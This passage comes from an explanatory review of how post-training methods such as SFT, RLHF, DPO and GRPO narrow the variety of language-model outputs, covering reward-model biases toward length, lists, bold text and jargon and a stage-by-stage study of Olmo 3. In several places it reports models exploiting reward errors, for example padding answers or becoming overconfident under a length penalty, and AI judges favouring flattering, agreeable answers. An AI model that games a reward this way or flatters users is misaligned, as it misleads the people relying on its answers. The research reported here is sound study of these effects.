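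A limit on the total KL divergence doesn't guarantee variety either. According to *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target divergence and adjusted β during training to reach it, raising β when the model had moved too far and lowering it when it had moved too little. In the three-style example, switching completely to the first style produces a divergence of 0.69, so any target above that would permit it. Divergence measures how far the model has moved, not whether it improved its answers or dropped alternatives.

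### Without the KL penalty

If β is zero, the objective is just the expected reward, which is the average reward of the answers the model gives. It is highest when the model gives only top-scoring answers. If several answers tie for the top score, every mixture of them has the same expected reward, so the mixture the model ends up with depends on how training proceeds.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this process in a simplified setting. A model chooses among a fixed list of outcomes, each with its own adjustable score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities *p*. Training raises the expected reward by gradient ascent in very small steps. The advantage *a* of an outcome is its reward minus the current average reward. The gradient for each outcome's score is its advantage multiplied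 by its current probability, so the ratio between two outcomes changes as follows:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one gains probability faster only because the model samples it more often. The gap between them grows, which makes the next update even more unequal. The paper calls this a rich-get-richer loop and concludes that collapse is inevitable.

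In the earlier mathematics problem, the two derivations earn equal rewards, but the loop still widens the gap between them. According to the equation, as wrong answers fall from 50% to 1%, the split between the derivations goes from 60–40 to about 83–17. At 0.1% wrong answers, it is about 93–7. With a KL penalty, the optimum would have kept the original split.

The equation also shows that the loop stops if every answer earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. The familiar derivation becomes more likely only while worse answers still lower the average reward, and the drift slows as they disappear. So "inevitable" refers to the end of an idealised process, and a real run may stop well before it. The paper also says that the result holds regardless of KL regularisation, which is true of the pressure from the expected-reward term, but a KL penalty pushes against that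 pressure, as the paper later acknowledges.

Sinha and colleagues trained an agent to walk across a grid to either of two end points with equal reward. Thirty-five paths led to the first end point and seven to the second. They used GRPO with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices spread out. The agent found both end points early on, but by the end of training nearly all its walks finished at the first. In writing, a stock opening may have the same advantage as the first end point if many wordings count as versions of it.

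They also trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on problems for which every valid answer is known. In one, the model had to propose block structures that match a given view from above. After GRPO with a KL penalty, its samples covered 32% of the valid structures, and drawing more samples added few new ones. The untrained model wasn't included in the comparison, so we can't tell how much variety training removed. But a version of the training that scaled rewards up for rare outcomes reached 90%, so the model was able to produce most of the missing structures.

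### From one prompt to others

The grid and the list of outcomes leave out the fact that a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that rewards an answer about lighthouses therefore also changes the cover letters the model writes. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, studied these side effects during training.

Before choosing a token, a language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and its final layer turns that vector into a score for every possible token. Tomihari divides the effect of each training update on other texts into two parts. The first depends only on how similar the feature vector of the training text is to that of the other text, and the second on how the update changes the way the model computes feature vectors. He proves that if no two feature vectors point in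 opposing directions, the first part of an update from a positively rewarded answer raises the sampled token's score the most in every other text. If a model earns a high reward for opening an answer with "Certainly", this part of the update makes it more likely to open other answers with "Certainly" too.

Feature vectors tend to point the same way. Across 500 prompts, their average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia 2.8B, a small open research model, and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. This suggests one way that rewards on separate prompts could produce a common style. But the theorem does not determine the net effect, because answers with negative rewards push their tokens down in the same way, and the second part of the update can distinguish between contexts.

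Tomihari first trained Pythia on example answers, then ran six passes of GRPO with eight answers per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.05. The rewards came from ArmoRM, an existing reward model, which he treated as the true standard. Any narrowing in this experiment therefore cannot be due to a mismatch between the reward and the stated goal, although ArmoRM is only a proxy for human readers.

Tomihari measured entropy at the first token of the answer. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely and low when a few dominate. The first token's probabilities depend only on the prompt, so the measurement doesn't vary with what the model writes next. Entropy fell with each pass over the data. Tomihari also took several full answers to each prompt and measured the average distance between them, using one embedding for meaning and another for style. Both distances fell during training.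 The pattern was the same with RLOO, a related algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

Tomihari attributes the fall in entropy mainly to high-reward answers. He split the training data by reward and ran one pass of RL. Afterwards, the average first-token entropy was 1.52 for the high-reward group and 2.44 for the low-reward group, equivalent to about 4.6 and 11.5 equally likely first tokens. This fits the theory, but he does not report each group's entropy before training. Answers to prompts that tend to earn high rewards may already have had more predictable openings.

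Another test sampled several answers from the model before and after RL and compared the best from each. RL improved the reward most when each model gave only one answer, and the gap narrowed as the number of answers increased. Some of the improvement therefore came from making the model more likely to give answers of a kind it already gave occasionally. To that extent, the higher reward and the loss of variety have the same cause.

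## How do flaws in the reward signal shape style?

Reward training can narrow a model's writing even when the reward is accurate, and real rewards are not accurate. Many of their errors concern style, because a reward model learns from a limited set of judgements and can pick up any surface feature that tended to appear in the winning answers. Suppose the score is the true quality *q* plus a bonus *b* for answers with some feature, such as a bulleted list. Let *f* be 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the rest. The formula for the optimum then becomes

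$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{q(y)/\beta}\,e^{b f(y)/\beta}$$

With a bonus of 0.05 and β at 0.02, the last factor is about 12 for an answer with a list. If the reference model used lists in 20% of its answers, and those answers were no better than the rest, the optimum uses them in 75% of answers. If the bonus is the same for every prompt, lists also spread to cover letters and advice on sleep. A consistent error pushes all prompts in the same direction, which lowers across-input diversity and helps to form a house style, whereas an error that varied randomly between answers would push different prompts in different directions.

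### Length

The best documented of these flaws is a bonus for length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm. They used three datasets: questions answered from web sources, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and conversations with machine-generated preferences. On the web questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted answers into 20-token bins by length and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Gains at equal length made up 2% of the total on the web questions, 27% on the conversations and 53% on the technical questions, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit.

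Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. On the web questions, simulated annotators (language models standing in for people) preferred this model to the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the conversations, they preferred the length-only model in 64% of comparisons, against 63% for ordinary RLHF. Any bias towards length in the annotators can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer texts than the length-only training did on both datasets, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, which pushed the model towards more descriptive answers. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful to readers.

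The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but on the web questions the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation. It also reduced the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so most of its earlier advantage over guessing had come from length. Changes to the RL step did less harm. Rescaling the rewards, for example, shortened the average answer to 128 tokens, and the annotators still chose the result in 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. No single change worked on all three datasets.

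Penalizing length can make a model more confident and less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with GRPO and subtracted up to eight points of reward for every 100 tokens. At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on factual questions that it answered in its own words fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Runs without the penalty stayed at the starting model's level on all these measures, so the penalty caused the change.

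Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern reward bias substitution, because optimisation moves from the feature the developers penalised to another that the reward model also favours. Hedges such as "probably" add length, so a model trained with a length penalty may cut them. It might also agree with users more often. When eight language models answered people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

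The same paper tested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length across a collection of answers and subtracts the trend. The average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers on general requests, and all five favoured longer ones on mathematics problems. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the model would learn from these remaining correlations. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections for various biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without creating another.

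### Lists, bold and emoji

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured formatting bias more directly in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected answers with a given feature, removed the feature and had several preference models choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the version with the feature, counting ties as half. GPT-4 Turbo acted as an AI judge, ArmoRM is the reward model from Tomihari's experiment, and Skywork-Critic is an open model that compares answers.

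| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | ArmoRM | Skywork-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 89.5 | 98 | 99.3 |
| Lists | 75.8 | 50.5 | 88.8 |
| Emoji | 86.8 | 55 | 97.3 |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5 | 34.5 | 77.8 |
| Links | 87.3 | 27 | 75 |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8 | 28.5 | 85 |

All three reward models rewarded bold text, but ArmoRM penalised some of the features that the other two rewarded. A model's formatting habits may therefore depend on which reward model its developers used.

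Very little data can bias a reward model towards lists or bold. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model on 71,600 comparisons, having removed every answer that contained either. The model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. After they added about 500 comparisons (0.7% of the data) in which the version with a list always won, it chose the list 77.5% of the time. Adding the same share of comparisons favouring bold raised the rate at which it chose bold from 57.5% to 88%.

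Training language models on these rewards increased the bias again. DPO on a fixed set of answers made bold and lists more common. PPO and online DPO, which samples fresh answers in each round, increased them further. Online DPO needed only 20,000 training pairs to reach roughly the level ordinary DPO reached with 60,000. Adding bold is much easier than improving an explanation, and a method that keeps sampling new answers gives the model more chances to be rewarded for it.

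Deleting every formatted answer from the preference data removed the bias, but it also discarded 57% of the comparisons and made the reward model worse. A better correction gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting. During training, the researchers penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting, and afterwards they discarded the formatting score. The preference for bold fell from 89% to 54.5%, and the preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 54%, with little loss on a standard test of reward models. However, these results come from fixed sets of answers, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of that kind can establish whether a correction will still work when a language model is trained on the corrected reward. In their proof, the same corrected reward works for one starting model but creates a new bias in another.

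Human voters respond to formatting too. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by asking visitors to vote between two models' answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) statistically removed the effects of length and Markdown (the markup that produces headings, bold and lists), and the ranking changed. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone. Arena acknowledges that positive answers may tend to be better, so adjusting for tone could also hide some real differences in quality.

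Reward models are sometimes right to prefer lists. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, each with and without a list. Reward models chose the version with the list 89.5% of the time, and the human majority vote favored it about as often. Lists suit many short factual questions. Problems arise when a reward model learns from such questions to favor lists in general, and training then teaches the language model to use them in condolence letters and stories.

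### Jargon, vagueness and agreement

The same method gave very different results for other features. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to be wordier, more technical, vaguer or more flattering, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. To cancel out side effects, they compared each altered answer with a second rewrite that removed the feature again. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four open reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs. In the paper's example of jargon, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Training on a reward that favours such sentences pushes a model towards prose that many readers find harder to follow.

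The reward models turned weak patterns in their training data into much stronger preferences. The people who labelled that data only slightly preferred jargon, choosing the answer that used it in 54.4% of the cases where just one did. Across all five features, the average correlation was +0.36 with reward model choices and −0.12 with human choices on the same pairs.

Reward models and AI judges differ in how often they favor agreement with the user. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate, though often on different pairs. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in roughly 75 to 85% of cases. Developers who replace human judges with AI judges like these would therefore reward flattery more than the people in this study did. Rewarding confidence can also produce answers that are convincing but wrong.

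To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took losing answers from the training data, had GPT-4o add one of the five features, and trained the reward model to score the altered answer below the winning one. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models now penalised these features more than people did. The method adds the feature only to losing answers, so the reward model can learn that the feature is always bad, even in answers where readers want it.

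### Familiar phrasing

The errors so far concern features that one can point to on the page. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general one, typicality bias, which is a tendency to prefer text that sounds familiar. They base the idea on psychological research showing that people like things they have met before and judge easily processed statements to be truer. As a measure of familiarity, they use the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives to the text. The reward is then

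$$r(y)=q(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where α is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The exponential of (α/β) log π_ref is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the π_ref already in front adds one to the exponent:

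$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

With an accurate reward, three equally good styles would keep their shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at any β. Typicality bias shifts the shares toward the most common style. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so we square the shares to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divide by their sum, 0.38. The new shares are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the effective number of styles falls from 2.80 to 2.35. If α is five times β, the exponent is 6 and the first style's share rises to 0.95. Because the bias favors some equally good answers over others, it matters most in tasks that have many of them, such as writing stories.

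To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from a relatively unfamiliar answer to a relatively familiar one (from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above) raised the chance of getting the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, some labelled partly or wholly by AI, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54 to 62% of the time.

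These numbers are good evidence of a bias, but they can't be put directly into the formula, because the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer and the estimate uses the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per unit of average log probability is only 0.0057 per unit of total. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, and the three shares hardly change (0.51, 0.30 and 0.19). With β at 0.001, the exponent is 6.7, and the first style's share rises to 97%. Typicality bias could therefore be almost harmless or remove most of the variety, depending on β. The paired answers were also matched only on correctness. A clearer or better organised answer may be both more probable under a base model and more helpful, in which case part of the measured bias is a justified preference for good writing.

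Zhang, Yu and colleagues respond by prompting the model for several answers with their probabilities, without changing the reward. A larger preference dataset would not solve the problem, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can retain the bias. The same paper found that some combinations of model and dataset produce outputs more varied than the target, so a biased reward does not guarantee collapse.

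### Raters who disagree

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer plain prose for a certain kind of question and 40% prefer a list. Neither group is wrong. A standard reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, and it fits the 60–40 split with a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of prose. If the reference model used both styles equally, the optimum depends on β as follows:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{prose})}{\pi^*(\text{list})}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\log(0.6/0.4)}{\beta}\right)=1.5^{\,1/\beta}$$

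At β = 1, the model writes prose 60% of the time, in proportion to the raters' preferences. At β = 0.1, the ratio of prose to the other style is about 58 to 1, so the model writes prose 98% of the time and the minority almost never gets the style it prefers. The reward model predicts the votes correctly, but reducing them to a single score loses information, because the same gap of 0.41 could equally mean that every rater is nearly indifferent. In that case, giving everyone prose would do little harm.

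Zhang, Yu and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues (2024) with showing that KL-regularised training amplifies majority-style answers. If voters are split 60–40 between two styles, collecting more votes from the same population only measures that split more precisely. Recording who cast each vote, or fitting separate rewards for different groups, would keep the information about who prefers which style.

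### When a higher score means a worse answer

All these errors become more damaging as optimisation continues. For example, a patient might ask how many tablets she may take in a day, and the reward might rise by 0.1 with every sentence of the answer. The first sentence gives the limit and the second gives the interval between doses, so the score and the usefulness of the answer rise together. The next eight sentences repeat the advice and reassure her. The score keeps rising, but the answer gets worse because she now has to search for the number she needs. This is the over-optimisation that Lambert describes. If the extra sentences didn't make the answer harder to use, its quality would level off instead of falling.

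A stronger KL penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point but does not change which features raise the reward. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty in training on the web questions, answers averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, but length still accounted for about 85% of the remaining gain in reward. According to a survey in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), averaging several reward models reduces the exploitation of errors but does not eliminate it, because the individual models often make the same mistakes.

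Tests of a reward model before RL may not predict which of its errors the language model will exploit, because training produces answers unlike those in the test. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes this problem in a large training run. The developers trained their AI judges on answers of many lengths and on adversarial examples, but these precautions frequently failed to prevent length bias once RL began. They therefore monitored answer length during training and recalibrated the judge whenever the model started to gain reward by writing more. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Ivison and colleagues (2024) in which the reward model with the highest score on a standard benchmark produced the weakest language model.

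### AI judges and written rubrics

Replacing people with an AI judge does not remove these flaws. In the preference data that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues examined, human voters and GPT-4 both favoured long answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4's preferences were generally stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emoji and links, which people did not. The published tests mostly cover judges from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have different preferences.

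Scoring answers on explicit criteria seems to reduce the bias toward length. In UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, the preferred answers were 13% longer than the rejected ones. They were 36% longer in a dataset where GPT-4 gave only an overall preference, and 20% longer in human votes from Chatbot Arena. The datasets contain different prompts and answers, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference. Separate criteria can also leave other biases in place. ArmoRM, which also scores several qualities separately, had almost no preference for lists but favored bold text 98% of the time.

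A written rubric should have similar strengths and limits. A requirement for exactly five artifacts leaves the judge almost no room for taste, but a requirement for clear communication will reward jargon if the judge mistakes technical vocabulary for precision. A checklist could also introduce a bias toward headings and bullets, which make each required item easy for a judge to find. To test for this, researchers would need to train matched models with and without the rubric and give their answers to the intended readers.

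The choice of judge may also affect how similar different companies' models become. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues note that a reward model built on Llama tends to favour answers from the Llama family. If several developers use the same judge, it rewards all their models for the same style, even if they began with different base models and training data.

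## Which stage of training removes the diversity?

Reward training can narrow a model's writing in several ways, but it usually follows SFT, which may already have removed much of the variety. Early observers did not have checkpoints from each stage to compare, and one attributed a model's striking loss of variety to RLHF, although OpenAI had not used RLHF to train it.

### A collapse wrongly attributed to RLHF

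In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, reported that a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3, text-davinci-002, gave nearly identical replies to "are bugs real?" even at a temperature of 1. The model often gave the next token a probability above 99%. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the original GPT-3 spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. When janus rewrote parts of an answer about bugs and let the model continue, it usually followed the change for a while, then returned to the conclusion that individuals must decide for themselves whether bugs are real. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the answers turned into nonsense without first becoming more varied.

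The post originally had RLHF in its title, but Janus added a correction after hearing from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from Conjecture, OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT. The follow-up also tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. That model did not share the preference for 97, and across four prompts for random numbers the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

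This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because it comes from a handful of prompts and covers only the next token. A commenter replied that text-davinci-003 wrote far less varied poems than its predecessor, and that next-token entropy might not reveal this kind of loss. The commenter gave the example of a model that OpenAI had accidentally over-optimised for positive sentiment, whose stories all ended up at a wedding party. Such stories can be worded in many ways, so each token could be hard to predict even though the ending was always the same.

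RLHF may also have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. Janus speculated that some of the highly rated samples came from RLHF models, in which case SFT could have passed on a loss of diversity that RLHF had caused. In the follow-up, text-davinci-003 did not show the same collapse, which is evidence against this explanation. OpenAI had published too little about either model for outsiders to determine whether it was correct.

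### SFT against RLHF

In a controlled comparison, Kirk and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT on about 120,000 posts and their summaries, then with PPO against a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each model at a temperature of 1. After PPO, the model's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than after SFT alone. But the NLI score, which is based on entailment and contradiction, did not differ meaningfully. Results were similar for five sizes of OPT, an older model family.

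Across different posts, the RLHF model's summaries were again less diverse in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but only slightly. Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This method uses the same reward model without RL, and its summaries were at least as diverse across posts as the SFT model's. The reward model's preferences alone therefore do not explain the small loss across posts, and the RL step must have contributed.

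When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, per-input diversity fell further, and so did performance. This is hard to reconcile with theory, since a very large penalty should keep the model close to the SFT model and so preserve its diversity. They do not explain the result, but it means that a developer cannot assume a stronger penalty will restore diversity.

The RLHF models did beat the SFT models on quality, as judged by GPT-4, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had seen in training. Both lost a similar amount of quality on the news articles. RLHF had a clearer advantage in instruction following. Its performance held up much better than SFT's on requests with several dependent steps, which differed most from the training data.

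Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between the instruction-following models. They suspect that their measures suit single sentences better than long answers. Another possible reason is that the example answers for SFT came from text-davinci-003, so the SFT model was imitating a model that had already gone through RLHF. The experiment shows that RLHF removed variety that SFT had left, but it has no diversity scores for the base model, so it can't show how much SFT had already removed.

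Other researchers have located the loss at different stages. According to the survey in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop in storytelling at DPO, and Dang and colleagues (2025) linked the loss in reasoning tasks to SFT.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, asked whether a model can reproduce the differences between people's concepts. In one task, people had picked the colour they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation" from 88 options, twice for each word. The repetition lets researchers compare how much each person's answers vary with how much people differ from each other. In another task, people had judged whether, for example, a finch is more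 similar to a whale or to a penguin.

Murthy and colleagues ran ten open models on both tasks, treating repeated runs of a model as separate people. No model matched the human range in the colour task. Models tuned on human or AI preferences were about as varied as their untuned or SFT-only counterparts, or less varied, except for Google's Gemma models when the researchers varied the temperature. The study extends the evidence beyond summaries, but it compares finished models, so where the counterpart is a base model, the difference includes the effects of both SFT and preference training.

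### One model family, stage by stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, University of Sheffield) measured the base model and every later stage. It covered 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the base model. Six come from two lines, Think and Instruct, that both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Think models reason before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. The other six are "RL-Zero" models, which Ai2 trained with RL directly from the base model. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For the Think models, they scored only the final answers.

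The main difference between the two lines is the SFT data. Think was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two models, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Instruct was trained on 2.2 million examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then went through DPO, on partly different data, and the same RL stage, a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The table shows the change in semantic distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

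| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. In their account, SFT on narrow data removes most of the variety, leaving less for DPO to remove than SFT on broader data does.

The Instruct row needs careful reading because Ai2 began that line's SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. Diversity fell from 100% of the base model's level to 38% after SFT on the Think data, rose to 62% after SFT on the Instruct data, then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after RL. This is good evidence that SFT has no fixed effect on diversity. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the Instruct data, since retraining a model that has already lost diversity may work differently from training a base model on the same examples.

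The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the semantic distances for the Instruct line on three of them:

| Task | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |

On stories, SFT removed about half of the base model's variety, and DPO and RL together removed another 14%. The Think line shows the same pattern, losing 56% at SFT. SFT therefore accounts for the largest loss in both lines on the kind of writing that draws most complaints about AI prose. On the news summaries, DPO removed the most.

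On GSM8K, DPO raised diversity, and RL then lowered it by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity. GSM8K alone accounts for more than half of the average RL loss in the Instruct row. RL also made correct answers more alike. The distance among them fell from 0.137 to 0.074, while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, so the removal of errors does not explain the whole loss. RL can narrow a model's correct answers considerably when rewards are verifiable and the task is close to the training data.

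Both lines ended up with similar diversity. The average distance was 0.32 in the base model, 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score for 16 answers fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as a floor on diversity that does not depend on the data. But the two lines share a base model, a first round of SFT, a pool of DPO prompts and an RL recipe, which could also explain the similarity.

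Training sometimes made wording more varied even as it made meaning less varied. In the Instruct line, the length-adjusted n-gram score for answers about contested values rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.68 after SFT and 0.70 at the end of training, while semantic distance fell from 0.408 to 0.090. The n-gram score rose similarly for stories but fell on GSM8K and XSum. The RL stage lowered it slightly on nearly all tasks in both lines, including tasks on which RL made the Think model's answers more varied in meaning. RLVR may therefore standardise wording a little even when it does not reduce the range of content.

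On the contested questions, contradictions still outnumbered entailments among Think's answers, but not among Instruct's. It remains unclear whether Think was expressing a range of views or was merely inconsistent.

### Removing errors and narrowing correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues recalculated semantic distance using only correct answers on six tasks with checkable results, to find out how much of the lost variety came from wrong answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the distance among all answers fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the final Instruct model. Among correct answers it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091, so most of the variety lost on this task consisted of incorrect programs.

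On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys format constraints that a program can check, 83% of the fall in diversity remained when only correct answers were counted. The share was 57 to 64% for mathematics and 38% for MBPP, another set of programming problems. These percentages are approximate. A problem counts only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts, and a weak base model does that mostly on easy problems, so its average may cover different problems from the trained model's.

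Stories and answers to contested questions can't be filtered for correctness, so the best available substitute is a quality judge. GPT-4.1 mini chose the final models' stories over the base model's in about 97% of comparisons. The models lost variety, but their individual stories improved, at least according to this one AI judge.

### Answers without reasoning

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this format could itself limit the diversity of their answers. To test that, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block, which forced the models to answer immediately. They report that this recovered no diversity, and conclude that the loss lies in the models' weights.

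Their own figures are less uniform than that. On the three summarisation tasks, the final Think model's semantic distance rose when it skipped the reasoning:

| Task | Distance with reasoning | Distance without | Wins with reasoning | Wins without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| News (XSum) | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

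The last two columns show how often GPT-4.1 mini preferred the model's summary to a reference summary. On Reddit posts, the distance came close to the base model's 0.353. Quality also fell sharply, so much of the added variety may have come from poor summaries. Without a way to filter those out, the experiment can't show how much of the variety is useful.

The conclusion is better supported for other kinds of writing. On contested questions, skipping the reasoning raised the distance only from 0.091 to 0.102. On stories, it rose from 0.199 to 0.245, still less than half of the base model's 0.540. The test was also unfamiliar to these models, which had never learned to answer without reasoning.

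### Does the Olmo result clear reinforcement learning?

The RL stage in Olmo 3 used verifiable rewards, and the preference judgements went into DPO. The experiment did not test RL against a reward model fitted to human preferences, which is where Kirk and colleagues found a large loss. The first table is therefore not enough to conclude that RL does little harm and that SFT is responsible for the loss.

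The teachers also matter. DeepSeek R1 had gone through long RL runs before it produced examples for Think, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF before Ai2 used its answers for Instruct. If reward training had narrowed those models, SFT would pass the narrowness on to Olmo, and anyone comparing Olmo's checkpoints would attribute it to SFT. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing examples from more teachers with different training, but their experiment does not isolate the teachers' effect. A direct test would be to train the same base model separately on answers by people, by base models and by reward-trained models, matched for topic and quality.

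The order of the stages also affects how much of the loss each one appears to cause. Suppose that SFT and RLHF, each used alone, would make a model open 90% of its cover letters in the same way. Whichever stage came first would leave the other little variety to remove, so a stage-by-stage comparison would attribute nearly all the loss to the first stage. This probably explains the small DPO loss in Think, where SFT had already removed most of the variety.

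The RL-Zero models avoid the problem of order because RL came first, when the base model's full variety was intact. They kept 93% of that variety, even without a KL penalty. But some of these runs changed the model very little, and a run that hardly changes a model's stories will also preserve their variety. On GSM8K, their accuracy on a single attempt ranged from 50 to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model. In story writing, for which they received no reward, the judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

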